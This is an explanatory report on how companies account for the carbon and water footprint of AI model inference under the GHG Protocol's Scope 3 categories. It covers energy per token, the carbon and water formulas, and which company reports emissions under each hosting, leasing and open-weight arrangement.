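# Scope 3 emissions of AI model use: estimating the carbon and water footprint of inference run by others

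## What are Scope 3 emissions, and what does running an AI model consume?

Scope 3 emissions are the greenhouse gases that a company causes indirectly through its suppliers and customers, excluding those from generating the energy it buys for its own use. The term comes from the GHG Protocol, whose accounting standards most companies and many laws use. A carmaker's Scope 3 emissions include those from making the steel it buys and from the fuel its customers burn. An AI developer's Scope 3 emissions can include those from generating the electricity that other people's computers use to run its models.

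Inference is the running of a trained model to produce an output, as opposed to training, which creates the model. Most inference happens in data centres. It uses electricity, which causes emissions when power stations burn fuel to generate it, and water, both to cool the servers and to generate the electricity. An organisation that wants to know these quantities often does not own the servers and has no meter on them, so it has to estimate the amounts.

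### Scopes and categories

GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* defines Scope 1 as emissions from sources a company owns or controls, such as boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that the company buys and uses. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions in its value chain.

Scope 3 has fifteen categories. The first eight are "upstream" and concern what a company buys; the other seven are "downstream" and mostly concern what it sells. The dividing line follows the money, with one exception that matters for AI: products that a company distributes without payment also count as downstream. Five of the categories come up repeatedly with AI models:

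- **Category 1, purchased goods and services:** emissions from producing whatever the company bought, up to the point of receipt. A customer's use of a hosted model (one that customers reach over the internet while someone else runs the servers) falls here.
- **Category 2, capital goods:** emissions from producing long-lived equipment that the company bought, such as servers and buildings.
- **Category 8, upstream leased assets:** emissions from operating equipment that the company rents, where its Scopes 1 and 2 do not already include them.
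- **Category 10, processing of sold products:** emissions of other firms that turn an intermediate product into a finished one.
- **Category 11, use of sold products:** emissions of end users who run the product, over its whole expected lifetime.

GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* (2011), which is still in force, contains the full text of these categories. GHG Protocol is revising the standard, and the working drafts in *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) include a sixteenth category for other value chain activities, so some of the wording may change.

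Suppose a laboratory develops a model, a hosting company runs it, and a bank pays the hosting company for access. The hosting company's servers use one kilowatt-hour of electricity answering the bank's questions. The emissions from generating that electricity are Scope 1 for the power station and Scope 2 for the hosting company. The same emissions are upstream Scope 3 for the bank, because they are part of a service it purchased, and downstream Scope 3 for the laboratory, because they come from somebody using its product.

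The GHG Protocol deliberately allows this overlap. A household appliance's electricity use, for example, appears in the accounts of the generator, the user, the manufacturer and the retailer, because the Protocol reasons that each can do something different to reduce it. As a result, adding up many companies' Scope 3 figures doesn't give a meaningful total. Which entry each company makes depends on contracts and on who controls the machines.

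### One inference, step by step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often parts of words and are also the units providers use for billing. When a request arrives, the server first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill. The accelerator (the specialised chip, usually a GPU, that does the arithmetic) works on all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores the intermediate results in a part of its memory called the key-value cache. The chip is fully busy during prefill, so it draws a lot of power, but only briefly.

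The model then produces the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chip cannot work on them all at once. For every token, it has to fetch the model's parameters and the stored cache from memory again, which takes much more of its time than the arithmetic does. The chip draws less power than in prefill, but an answer can take hundreds or thousands of these steps.

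Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, separately measured the energy used to process a prompt and to generate output, running two small models of seven and eight billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 chip. With efficient serving software, the larger model processed a prompt of about 112,000 tokens in 3.5 seconds, using roughly 1,000 joules, or 0.009 joules per token. Generating one output token took 750 to 850 times as much energy as processing one input token.

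That ratio may not apply to commercial servers, because the experiment ran one request at a time. Commercial servers batch requests, so the chip fetches the parameters once and uses them for many requests at once. Batching is the main reason the energy per request varies for the same model. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, tested 46 generative models on newer Nvidia chips and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. However, each token takes longer to appear with larger batches, and the saving levels off as the chip approaches full use.

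Memory also limits the batch, because every request in it needs its own key-value cache and long answers need large ones. Chung and colleagues ran one model, Qwen 3 32B, both as an ordinary chatbot and in a reasoning mode that writes out long working before it answers:

| Qwen 3 32B on one Nvidia B200 chip | Ordinary chat | Problem solving with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 requests | 128 requests |
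| Average output | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Energy per output token | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per response | 95 J | 2,192 J |

So a longer response takes more energy both because it has more tokens and because each token takes more energy. Across the language models in the study, a reasoning response took on average 25 times the energy of a chat response.

Batching should also narrow the gap between input and output tokens, because it cuts much of the repeated fetching during decode, while prefill already uses the chip's full capacity. The size of this effect is unsettled, and Ruf and Detyniecki left it for later work. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026), which presents a method for customers of hosted models, weights an input token at 0.30 of an output token, far above 1/750. For a coding assistant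 that reads whole files and writes a few lines, the estimated footprint depends mostly on which of these two weights is used.

Many requests open with the same words, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot or the earlier turns of a conversation. The server can also save energy by keeping the key-value cache for that opening and skipping its prefill next time. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *PrefixBench-H100*, sent a small model a series of prompts that shared an opening of 8,192 tokens. About 92% of the input came from the cache, and in one of the two serving programs they tested, the wait for the first output token fell from 345 to 53 milliseconds. Generating the answer still takes the same energy, so the energy saving over a whole request is proportionally smaller than the drop in waiting time.

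*Prompt caching*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, gives a default cache lifetime of five minutes, which restarts at each use, and lists prices for cached input of 2.5% to 10% of the ordinary input price. The discount is a commercial decision and doesn't measure energy use, but because of it cached tokens appear on a separate line of the customer's bill, so an estimator can treat them differently.

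### From energy to carbon and water

Once there is a figure for the energy of the computing, two short formulas give the carbon and the water:

Carbon = computing energy × PUE × carbon intensity

Water = computing energy × (on-site WUE + PUE × off-site water per kWh)

Computing energy is the electricity servers use, in kilowatt-hours. Strictly, it covers the whole server, including its processors, memory and fans. Many studies measure only the accelerators, so their results are a lower bound.

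PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour used for computing requires another 0.2 kWh for cooling, pumps and losses in power distribution. The industry average in 2026 was 1.52, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), but many old, small sites raise that average. Weighted by capacity, the average was 1.36, and new large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower.

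Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, measured in kilograms of CO2 equivalent, a unit that puts different gases on one scale. It varies with the local grid and with whether the accountant uses the grid's average or the company's power contracts. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) applies the carbon formula to a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, using carbon intensities of 0.332 for a data centre in Texas and about 0.35 for one in Iowa.

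The water formula is the work of Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*. WUE, or water usage effectiveness, is the number of litres consumed per kilowatt-hour, and it has an on-site part and an off-site part. On site, many data centres get rid of heat by evaporating water. Off site, power stations evaporate water too, and hydroelectric reservoirs lose it from their surface. PUE multiplies only the off-site term because on-site WUE is already a figure per kilowatt-hour of computing, whereas the power station has to generate the electricity for the pumps and fans as well. (Morrison and colleagues apply PUE to both terms. It makes no difference to their results, since they put their on-site water use at zero.)

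Water withdrawal is everything a site takes from a river, aquifer or main. Consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. Li and colleagues cite averages for American power generation of about 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour, so confusing the two would put an estimate off by a factor of about fourteen. The formula gives consumption only if consumption figures go into it.

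Suppose a model answers one million requests, each using 360 joules of computing energy, for a total of 360 million joules, or 100 kWh. The numbers in this example are round and illustrative, and don't describe any particular service. Suppose also that PUE is 1.2, carbon intensity is 0.4 kg per kWh, on-site WUE is 0.5 litres per kWh, and off-site water use is 3 litres per kWh.

Carbon = 100 × 1.2 × 0.4 = 48 kg of CO2 equivalent

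Water = 100 × (0.5 + 1.2 × 3) = 100 × 4.1 = 410 litres

That comes to about 0.05 grams of CO2 equivalent and 0.4 millilitres of water per request. Of the 410 litres, 50 evaporate at the data centre and the other 360 at the power station. With the industry's average PUE of 1.52 instead of 1.2, the same million requests would cause 61 kg of emissions and consume 506 litres of water.

The water inputs are less certain. Li and colleagues tabulated Microsoft's data centre locations, some still under construction, and found on-site values from zero to 1.9 litres per kWh and off-site values from 1.3 to 9.5. A dry cooling system consumes no water on site but usually needs more electricity, so more water evaporates at the power station. Figures are also often missing. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 study funded by Amazon Web Services and summarised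 on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, covers twenty large operators, seven of which publish no WUE.

Neither formula includes the making of the hardware. Embodied emissions are those from manufacturing and transporting the equipment, and an estimator spreads them over its working life. Morrison and colleagues assumed 463 kg of CO2 equivalent per GPU and a life of four years, which gives 0.013 kg for each hour. They had to borrow the 463 kg from an earlier study, as Nvidia had published no figure of its own. Llopis-Garcia puts embodied hardware at 2.8% of the inference footprint of a mid-sized model on a grid of world-average carbon intensity. On a cleaner grid the share is higher, because the electricity part shrinks and the hardware part stays where it is. (A company that buys the servers does not spread anything in its own Category 2 account: GHG Protocol has it enter the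 full amount in the year of purchase.)

### Who runs the model

The same formulas apply to everyone, but whether someone has the data to use them depends on where the model runs. There are three common arrangements.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers has the power readings, request logs and cooling data itself. Google could publish an energy figure for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps because, as Llopis-Garcia notes, it drew on telemetry from its own machines, including idle ones.

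A developer may instead rent servers from a cloud company. The developer then knows how many tokens it served and how many accelerator-hours it paid for, while the cloud company knows how much electricity and water the building used. They can fill the gap by sharing data. When Morrison and colleagues trained their models, they logged the GPUs' power use and got the PUE from the data centre providers.

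A developer may instead release the weights, the file of learned parameters that makes up the model. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines. The developer then receives no requests, token counts or power readings, and does not know which chips people use, how large their batches are, which grid supplies their electricity, or when they stop using the model. Download counts are a poor substitute because one copy may sit unused while another serves millions of people.

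Makers of ordinary goods also can't measure their customers' energy use, but they still estimate Category 11 emissions. In an example from the GHG Protocol's standard, IKEA estimated about six million tonnes by multiplying the average power of its appliances and lamps by their typical hours of use and expected lifetimes. This method works for refrigerators because they have a rated power and households use them in much the same way, but a file of model parameters has no rated power or typical hours of use.

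Morrison and colleagues wrote that they "do not collect or report data about real usage" of their released models. Instead, they simulated usage by sending 2,400 sample prompts to each model on a single GPU. This gave them the energy used per request but not the number of requests people were making, so they calculated how many it would take for inference to use as much energy as training. In some of their scenarios, it would take a few billion requests.

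## In whose accounts does one inference belong?

Suppose a power station emits one tonne of CO2 equivalent while generating electricity for servers that run a language model. The station's operator reports that tonne in Scope 1. Who controls the servers mostly determines which other companies report it and in which category. The table applies the GHG Protocol's definitions to five arrangements. It assumes that the electricity comes from the grid, that any customer is a paying business, and that every company counts the operations it controls as its own.

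| Where the model runs | Scope 1 or 2, besides the power station | Upstream Scope 3 | Downstream Scope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | Developer, Scope 2 | Customer, Category 1 | Nobody |
| Cloud servers that the developer rents | Cloud company, Scope 2 | Developer, Category 1 or 8; customer, Category 1 | Nobody |
| Customer's own servers, with downloaded weights | Customer, Scope 2 | Nobody | Developer, Category 11 |
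| Servers of a third-party host that sells access to downloaded weights | Host, Scope 2 | Host's customer, Category 1 | Developer, Category 11 or 10 |
| A consumer's device | Nobody | Nobody | Developer and device maker, Category 11 |

The developer has no Scope 3 entry in the first row because, under the GHG Protocol, a company reports each emission only once. A tonne in the developer's Scope 2 cannot also appear in its Scope 3 as use of a sold product. If the developer burns gas in its own turbines beside the data centre, it emits the tonne itself, in place of the power station, and reports it in Scope 1.

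When a developer runs its model on a rented cloud, the customer pays the developer and may not know which cloud company runs the servers. The emissions still belong in the customer's Category 1, because that category covers all emissions from producing a service, including those of the supplier's own suppliers.

A customer that runs downloaded weights on its own servers buys no AI service, so it reports the electricity under Scope 2. The developer reports the use under Category 11 if free weights count as a sold product. If the customer rents the servers instead, the cloud company usually reports the electricity under Scope 2 and the customer reports it under Category 1 or 8.

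The developer's category is least certain when a third party hosts the model. Category 11 covers the Scope 1 and 2 emissions of end users, but the end user here is the host's customer, who uses hardly any electricity of its own to send a prompt. The developer can still use Category 11 by treating the host as the user of the weights, or it can use Category 10 by treating the weights as an intermediate product that the host turns into a service. Both categories are downstream Scope 3.

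Households keep no greenhouse gas accounts, so nobody reports the emissions in Scope 2 when a model runs on a private phone. When it runs on a work laptop, the employer does. The phone's maker counts the emissions in Category 11, as part of those from the electricity the phone will use over its life. The developer's share is harder to define, because a program is only one of many things that use a device's power. The draft slides of GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Technical Working Group Meeting* (2026) include a similar question about whether the supplier of software that controls a hybrid car's engine should count the energy of the computing, the fuel as well, or neither. Under the existing rule for physical components, the manufacturer of a car's motor counts the emissions from using the motor but not those from the rest of the car.

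The tonne covers only generating the electricity. Mining the fuel and losing power in transmission to the data centre cause further emissions, and whoever reports the electricity in Scope 2 reports these under Scope 3, Category 3 (fuel- and energy-related activities).

### Operational control

Before a company can sort its emissions into scopes, it has to decide which operations count as its own. The GHG Protocol offers three methods. Under equity share, a company counts emissions in proportion to its ownership stake. Under financial control, it counts all the emissions of operations whose policies it can direct for its own economic benefit. Under operational control, it counts all the emissions of operations where it has "full authority to introduce and implement its operating policies". GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) reports that only 2% of the companies that disclosed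 emissions in 2023 to CDP, an environmental reporting platform, used equity share.

A developer that runs its own data centre clearly has operational control, since it decides which servers to install and how to run them, and a customer that sends prompts to someone else's model clearly does not. Control is harder to assign in colocation, where an operator provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. The operator buys the electricity, but the tenants decide how much their servers use.

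Colocation companies disagree about who should report the electricity used by customers' equipment. Equinix reports it itself, saying that it controls the power purchased. Iron Mountain puts it in Scope 3 because the customer controls its use, and thinks the mixture of methods has probably led to double reporting of Scope 2. Akamai, which rents space from many data centre companies, found the same differences among them. The *Future of Internet Power GHG Emissions Report*, from the sustainability business network BSR, pointed out that two parties may both count the same electricity in Scope 2, but only the one that owns the renewable attributes can call it zero-carbon.

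A landlord and tenant can also both follow the rules and still produce two Scope 2 entries, or none, because they are allowed to choose different methods. The next table combines the standard's rules for landlords and tenants under an operating lease, an ordinary rental in which the landlord keeps the risks and rewards of ownership. Category 13, downstream leased assets, is the landlord's counterpart to Category 8.

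| Operating lease | Tenant uses operational control | Tenant uses financial control |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord uses operational control | Tenant: Scope 2. Landlord: Category 13 | Tenant: Category 8. Landlord: Category 13 |
| Landlord uses financial control | Both: Scope 2 | Tenant: Category 8. Landlord: Scope 2 |

By default, nobody counts the electricity in Scope 2 in the top right cell, and it is counted twice in the bottom left cell. A tenant that uses the operational method can still put the electricity in Category 8 if it can show that it doesn't control the leased equipment and says so in its report.

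Rented computing can fall in Category 8 either because the tenant chose the financial control approach or because it lacks operational control over what it rents. Category 8 takes precedence over Category 1, which covers only purchases that do not belong in Categories 2 to 8. It can be hard to tell a lease from a service. Akamai argues that contracted infrastructure with its own power use belongs in Category 8, and that companies sometimes put it in Category 1 by mistake because they work from what they spent. The standard's wording somewhat limits this argument, since Category 8 is for companies that operate leased assets. A bank that calls a hosted model does not operate leased assets, while a developer that rents whole GPU servers for months, installs its own software on them and decides their load is much closer to being a tenant.

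The choice of category also changes which emissions must be counted. Category 1 requires all emissions from producing the service, including those from making the servers, while Category 8 requires only the emissions from operating them and leaves manufacturing optional. Two developers with identical contracts could therefore report different totals even if they calculated the same electricity use.

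The revision of the standard may change some of these boundaries. GHG Protocol proposes to drop equity share, recommend financial control and keep operational control as an alternative. The working draft also replaces "full authority" with "power or practical ability" to direct an operation's policies or daily activities, particularly those that affect its emissions. Where several parties share control, the one with the greatest power would have operational control. A developer might have a cloud company's building to itself and choose the model, batch size and hours of work, while the cloud company chooses the cooling system and power contract. It isn't obvious which has the greater power over emissions, and under the new wording the developer might have to count the electricity in its own Scope 2. The guidance on leased assets, which would have to deal with such cases, is still to be revised.

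### Several accounts for one tonne

The scope definitions are meant to prevent the error of counting the same emissions twice in Scope 2, but they intentionally allow one company's Scope 2 to overlap with another's Scope 3. This overlap can be large. An example in the GHG Protocol's Scope 3 standard follows electricity through four companies. Mining and transporting the coal emits 5 tonnes, and burning it in a power station emits 100. A utility then loses a tenth of the electricity in its wires and sells the rest to a business.

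| Company | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mine | 5 t | 0 | 100 t | 105 t |
| Power station | 100 t | 0 | 5 t | 105 t |
| Utility | 0 | 10 t | 95 t | 105 t |
| Business that uses the electricity | 0 | 90 t | 15 t | 105 t |

Each of the four companies correctly reports 105 tonnes, so their reports add up to 420 tonnes, four times the actual emissions.

The same thing happens with a model on a rented cloud. The power station, the cloud company, the developer and the customer each report the tonne, so their accounts add up to four tonnes. If the developer moves the model to its own data centre and uses the same amount of electricity, the sum falls to three. If the customer builds the model into a product and sells it to another business, the sum rises by one. Because the sum depends on how many companies are between the power station and the last user, it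 can't be used to estimate AI's total emissions. Such an estimate has to count the electricity once, for example at the data centres.

The overlap is useful because each company can reduce the same emissions in its own way. The cloud company can install more efficient chips, for example, and the developer can release a model that generates shorter reasoning. If only the server operator had to report, a developer could sell a wasteful model without any effect on its own accounts.

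Reductions overlap as well. If the developer halves the energy per answer, the cloud company's Scope 2 falls by half a tonne, and so do the Scope 3 figures of the developer and the customer. GHG Protocol advises companies to acknowledge the overlap, for instance by describing the reduction as joint work with their partners. If the reduction earns credits or has a monetary value, GHG Protocol calls for a contract that settles which company owns it.

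### Category 1 or Category 11?

Software companies have argued about what a vendor should enter in its own accounts since before AI became a large part of their business. *Accounting for Scope 3 Use-Phase Emissions for Software Companies* (Levy and Azim, 2026), a BSR white paper, reports on a roundtable of software companies that included AVEVA, Coupa, Sage and SAP. It draws on the members' discussions, desk research, and interviews with cloud providers, carbon accounting firms, industry coalitions and other software companies. The paper does not count how many companies follow each practice, so it is better evidence of what the practices are than of how common they are.

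It reports that most software companies put their cloud emissions in Category 1 and few calculate Category 11. Companies with some software still running on their own or customers' premises tend to calculate Category 11, while those that rely mainly on cloud providers tend to use only Category 1. Sage, which sells both on-premises and cloud versions of its accounting and payroll software, has emissions in both categories. For AVEVA, whose customers run its software in data centres and industrial plants, the use phase is the largest part of Scope 3.

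Companies that do not calculate Category 11 gave three reasons: they lack operational control over the cloud infrastructure, they cannot get detailed enough data for each product, and the standards are unclear. The first reason is odd as stated, because Scope 3 consists of emissions from sources that someone else controls. Carmakers, for example, report emissions from their customers' driving. A better version of the argument is that the software customer doesn't control the servers either. The lack of detailed data affects the quality of an estimate in either category but, as Levy and Azim note, does not settle which category is right. The third reason, unclear standards, is a real problem.

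Many interviewees saw little difference between the two categories in what a company could do to reduce emissions. This is plausible, since more efficient code or a cleaner data centre cuts emissions by the same amount under either. But the white paper also argues, in its introduction, that reporting in Category 1 hides important sources of emissions and possible ways to reduce them. The two views are compatible if the category affects what managers and investors notice but not which technical improvements are possible. Emissions from running the product are easy to overlook when they are reported in the same total as those from consultants and office furniture.

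SAP, one of the roundtable's members, has a rule that avoids most of the argument. It allocates emissions by where the energy is used and who controls the infrastructure:

- If customers run the software on their own servers, or on a third party's servers operated for them, SAP reports the emissions in Category 11.
- If SAP runs the servers, the emissions are in its Scopes 1 and 2.
- If SAP buys capacity from a large cloud provider, they are in Category 1.
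- If SAP leases space or equipment without operational control, they are in Category 8.

No emission appears twice in SAP's accounts, and each entry has a counterpart in the customer's. Emissions from software run on the customer's premises are Scope 2 for the customer and Category 11 for SAP. Emissions from software run in SAP's cloud are Category 1 for the customer, whichever scope or category SAP has to report them under. The rule gives the first three rows of the table of arrangements for AI without further interpretation. It fits the fourth row less well, because a host sells access to a model on its own behalf, whereas SAP's third parties act for the customer.

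Under this rule, when a customer moves from its own servers to a data centre that SAP runs, the emissions shift from SAP's Category 11 to its Scopes 1 and 2. SAP's reported operational emissions then rise, even if the move saved electricity. Such a move may well save electricity. Sage compared two of its products and found that cloud versions often had lower emissions, although the size of the reduction depended on how the analysts divided shared servers among their users. An AI developer that replaces downloadable models with hosted ones would see the same shift, so a year-to-year comparison of its accounts needs to include Category 11 as well as Scopes 1 and 2.

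The alternative is to report the running of cloud software in Category 11 as well. The GHG Protocol standard gives some support for this, since it lists "web-based software" among the products whose direct use emissions a company must count. The change would also make vendors easier to compare. At present, two companies can sell the same program to similar customers and report its use under different headings, only because one sells a licence and the other a subscription. Software would also be reported more like hardware, where the electricity that a sold machine uses always goes in Category 11. Levy and Azim describe a version that depends on the contract, in which the vendor uses Category 1 for cloud subscriptions it buys itself and Category 11 where the customer owns the subscription.

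The standard's general definitions, however, weigh against using Category 11. Downstream emissions are those that occur after a sale and after control has passed to somebody else, and the buyer of a hosted service never takes control of the software or the servers. Category 11 also consists of end users' Scope 1 and 2 emissions, while the electricity for a hosted model is in the Scope 2 of whoever runs the data centre. The objection is stronger for a developer with its own servers. Moving the electricity to Category 11 would take it out of Scope 2, where the company's most direct responsibilities are, and reporting it in both places would break the rule against counting an emission twice. Category 11 would also be hard to apply in practice, because companies must report a product's emissions over its whole expected lifetime in the year of sale, and a service that customers pay for by the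 token has no obvious lifetime.

The present text better supports the case against Category 11, at least for hosted models. "Web-based software" is a single entry in a table of examples, with no method attached, and it cannot easily override the definition of downstream emissions. Supporters of Category 11 mostly want the emissions from running a product to be visible, and a vendor can make them visible by reporting them on a separate line within Scope 2 or Category 1.

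In April 2026, GHG Protocol's working group considered two ways to clear this up, using SAP as its case study. One would keep the present categories and add worked examples for software. The other would create a subcategory for digital products within Category 11, with separate rules for storage, networks and computing, and let companies report year by year instead of over a product's lifetime. The second would be clearer, but companies whose emissions targets include Category 11 might have to recalculate their baseline. According to the slides, most software with AI built in will use purchased tokens, which belong in Category 1. That covers software companies that buy access to a model but doesn't settle what the model's developer should do.

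An answer will take time, because GHG Protocol expects to release a draft for public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and the final standard in the last quarter of 2028 (*Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan*, 2026). Until then, Levy and Azim recommend that companies track the two figures separately, which would at least let a reader move them from one category to the other.

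## Must a developer count the use of weights it has released?

Under the current GHG Protocol, a company that releases a model's weights probably has to count the electricity other people use to run them in Category 11, even if the download was free and the company doesn't know the users. This is uncertain because it depends on a few words written in 2011 without AI in mind. The standard also gives no workable method for calculating the figure.

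### What Category 11 requires

Category 11 divides the emissions from using a product into two classes. Companies must report direct use-phase emissions, which come from fuels, products that consume fuel or electricity, and products that release greenhouse gases themselves. They may also report indirect use-phase emissions, which come from products whose use requires something else to consume energy, such as clothes that need washing or a saucepan that needs a stove.

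A file of weights is like the saucepan because a separate device, the accelerator, draws the power. GHG Protocol makes the same point about software in general in slides for a February 2026 meeting of the working group revising the standard. But if "web-based software" has direct emissions, as the standard's table of examples indicates, a language model surely does too.

The example is more persuasive for released weights than for hosted models. Anyone who downloads weights takes control of them, so the example does not conflict with the definition of downstream emissions. But the working group has not yet decided whether companies are treating the example correctly.

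A draft that the group discussed in March 2026 would define the classes differently. "Core" emissions would come from the energy a product consumes while doing what it is meant to do, "dependent" emissions from other products it needs in order to work, and "ancillary" emissions from other products that run at the same time but aren't needed. GHG Protocol applied these definitions to an app for ordering boxes of groceries. The computing that the app needs on a user's laptop is core, sending data over the network is dependent, and the laptop's fans and unrelated programs are ancillary. According to the slides, the draft has explicit clauses for digital products because, strictly speaking, the laptop consumes the energy, not the app.

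Under that scheme, emissions from the accelerator's work on prompts would be core emissions of the model, while those from its idle time might be only ancillary. The distinction could matter a good deal, because a private server that answers a few requests an hour is idle most of the time.

### Free downloads and built-in models

The standard defines a product as "any good or service", so weights qualify. It is less clear whether weights released for free count as "sold", the word used in the category's name and description. Elsewhere, the standard counts products distributed without payment as downstream, so the most coherent reading is that "sold" covers both paid and free products. GHG Protocol still lists "freemium" products, which have a free basic version and a paid upgrade, as an open question for the revision because the text uses the word "sold".

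Under the narrow reading, a company could remove its users' emissions from its accounts by charging nothing for the model, while still earning money from it through hosting, support or advertising. This is a good reason to prefer the broad reading, but it does not prove that the drafters intended it.

Many downloaded models end up inside another firm's product, such as a customer-service program. The standard calls such a product "intermediate" if it needs further processing or inclusion in something else before the end consumer uses it. By analogy with the rule for a car's motor, the developer would count the electricity used to run the model but not the rest of the program. GHG Protocol did not reopen that rule in April 2026, but it was considering how to treat parts that use no energy themselves but affect how much the whole machine uses, such as bearings and insulation. Their makers might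 be required to report a share of the machine's emissions, allowed to report it, or not report any. If the group decided that software consumes no energy, a model would be treated like the bearings, and its developer might have no duty to report emissions from its use.

The 2011 standard does not define "processing" or "use." The March draft defines processing as whatever happens to a product before the final product performs its intended function, and use as the final product performing that function. Under these definitions, fine-tuning (further training on new data) would count as processing, in Category 10, and answering prompts would count as use, in Category 11.

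One of the draft's examples suggests how a developer might keep inference out of Category 11. Polyethylene resin is meant to become plastic goods, so its use ends once a factory has moulded it. Later use of the goods is at most a "facilitated" activity, which would belong in the proposed sixteenth category. A developer might say the same of a base model, which others are expected to fine-tune, and so exclude all later inference. The analogy is weak because a fine-tuned model still runs the original's parameters, or slightly altered copies of them, for every token, and those parameters largely determine how much electricity it uses. But the draft would judge a product's intended function by its design, specifications and documented purpose, regardless of how people actually use it, and developers write that documentation themselves.

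### The drafts on digital products

In slides from April 2026, GHG Protocol staff wrote that Category 11 suits physical goods better than software and that companies interpret it differently, so readers can't compare or fully trust the results. Several outside bodies have published methods for digital products, but GHG Protocol considers them inconsistent with one another and poorly suited to AI. According to the staff, AI workloads need so much more computation that they "may require separate more detailed methods", but the slides do not propose any.

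If GHG Protocol only adds examples to the existing classes, developers will still follow the same rules as refrigerator makers, with more guidance on which parts of storage, networking and computing count as direct. A subclass for digital products would instead specify which of those stages developers must count.

The staff saw no scientific reason to prefer either option, since the choice is about classification. Keeping the existing classes imposes no burden on companies but leaves room for conflicting interpretations. A subclass would be more transparent but would create apparent discrepancies between the rules for software and those for physical goods. For released weights, the subclass seems better, provided that computing on third parties' machines is one of the compulsory stages, which the slides leave open.

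All of this is draft material for discussion, and no consultation text has appeared. GHG Protocol also published a progress update in March 2026 but did not invite comments on it. According to Terrascope, a carbon accounting firm, GHG Protocol confirmed in July that the Scope 3 standard will merge with the Corporate Standard, the Scope 2 Guidance and an ISO standard into a single text. Until that text takes effect, developers have to work with the 2011 wording.

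### Lifetime or annual counting

The present rule counts a product's lifetime emissions in the year of sale. The alternative is to report emissions in the year they occur, for every copy still in use. The GHG Protocol calls this "stock-based" counting, or "usage-based" where the company has measurements such as traffic statistics.

SAP applies the present rule to programs that customers run on their own servers. It estimates the computing, storage and network resources that each program needs, makes assumptions about how heavily customers use it, and adds the data centre's overhead. GHG Protocol reports that SAP treats a program's lifetime as ending on its announced "end of maintenance" date, after which SAP no longer supports it.

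In this invented example, a company sells 1,000 copies of a program at the start of 2026, another 500 at the start of 2027, and none after that. Each copy uses 10,000 kWh a year on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh, so it causes 4 tonnes of emissions a year. Maintenance ends at the end of 2030, so the first copies have a life of five years and the later ones four.

| Year | Lifetime counting | Annual counting |
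|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20,000 t | 4,000 t |
| 2027 | 8,000 t | 6,000 t |
| 2028 | 0 | 6,000 t |
| 2029 | 0 | 6,000 t |
| 2030 | 0 | 6,000 t |
| Total | 28,000 t | 28,000 t |

The totals agree only while the assumptions stay the same. If the company decides in 2029 to extend maintenance by two years, and every customer keeps using the program, the program will cause another 12,000 tonnes. Annual counting includes these in 2031 and 2032, but lifetime counting omits them unless the company corrects its old reports.

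Lifetime counting also makes durable products look bad. GHG Protocol illustrates this with a phone company loosely based on Fairphone. Two of its handsets each use 3.5 kWh a year when new, but one lasts six years and the other eight. If battery ageing is ignored, the company would report 21 kWh for the first and 28 kWh for the second, a third more for the longer-lasting phone. The standard recommends publishing lifetimes and annual figures alongside the total so that readers aren't misled.

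Lifetime counting has the advantage of reflecting a better design at once. If a company halves the energy use of its new product, the reported figure for each unit halves that year. Under annual counting, old units still in use hide the improvement for a while. The working group was considering four arrangements: report both ways, make lifetime counting the main method with annual counting as a supplementary figure, do the reverse, or let companies choose, which would make comparison even harder.

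A forecast also needs a carbon intensity for future years. GHG Protocol tested ways of estimating this for an electric car with a ten-year life, using past data from many countries. Keeping the grid's carbon intensity fixed gave a mean error of 12%, and extrapolating from earlier trends gave 16%. Changes in the grid are therefore a tolerable source of error when a company knows which country the electricity is used in, but a developer usually doesn't know this for released weights that others run.

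### How long does a set of weights last?

GHG Protocol noted in its April slides that "lifetime" is less intuitive for software. A physical lifetime is almost meaningless for weights, because a file doesn't wear out and anyone can copy it. SAP's rule offers a substitute only where a developer has promised support until some date, and a free release often comes with no such promise. Even where there is a date, a downloaded model works just as well after support ends, so its users have less reason to stop using it than a business that depends on SAP's updates has to stop using an unsupported program.

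The count could also end when a successor is released or when downloads fall below some level. The choice matters more when use declines slowly. Suppose running a model causes 1,000 tonnes of emissions in its first year. If use halves every year, the total is 1,938 tonnes over five years and 2,000 with no end date, so the cut-off hardly matters. If use stays level, the total is 5,000 tonnes over five years and 10,000 over ten. Rapid decline may be more common for general chat models, because the field has moved fast. Use could stay level for a small model in a factory's control system or in a phone that nobody updates.

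The year of sale is also unclear. It could be the year the developer published the weights or the year of each download. If every download is a sale, a model released in 2026 will keep adding to the developer's emissions accounts for as long as people download it, and the developer will have to guess how many downloads lead to actual use.

Under annual counting, a developer doesn't need to estimate how long its product will be used, which is why some commenters to GHG Protocol want it for software. The developer still needs to know how much people use the model. A program that reports back to its maker can supply that figure, but weights have no such function. GHG Protocol also does not know what should happen to annual reports when a company closes. After a start-up fails, people continue to use electricity running its weights, but the company is no longer there to report it.

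### Fine-tuned and compressed descendants

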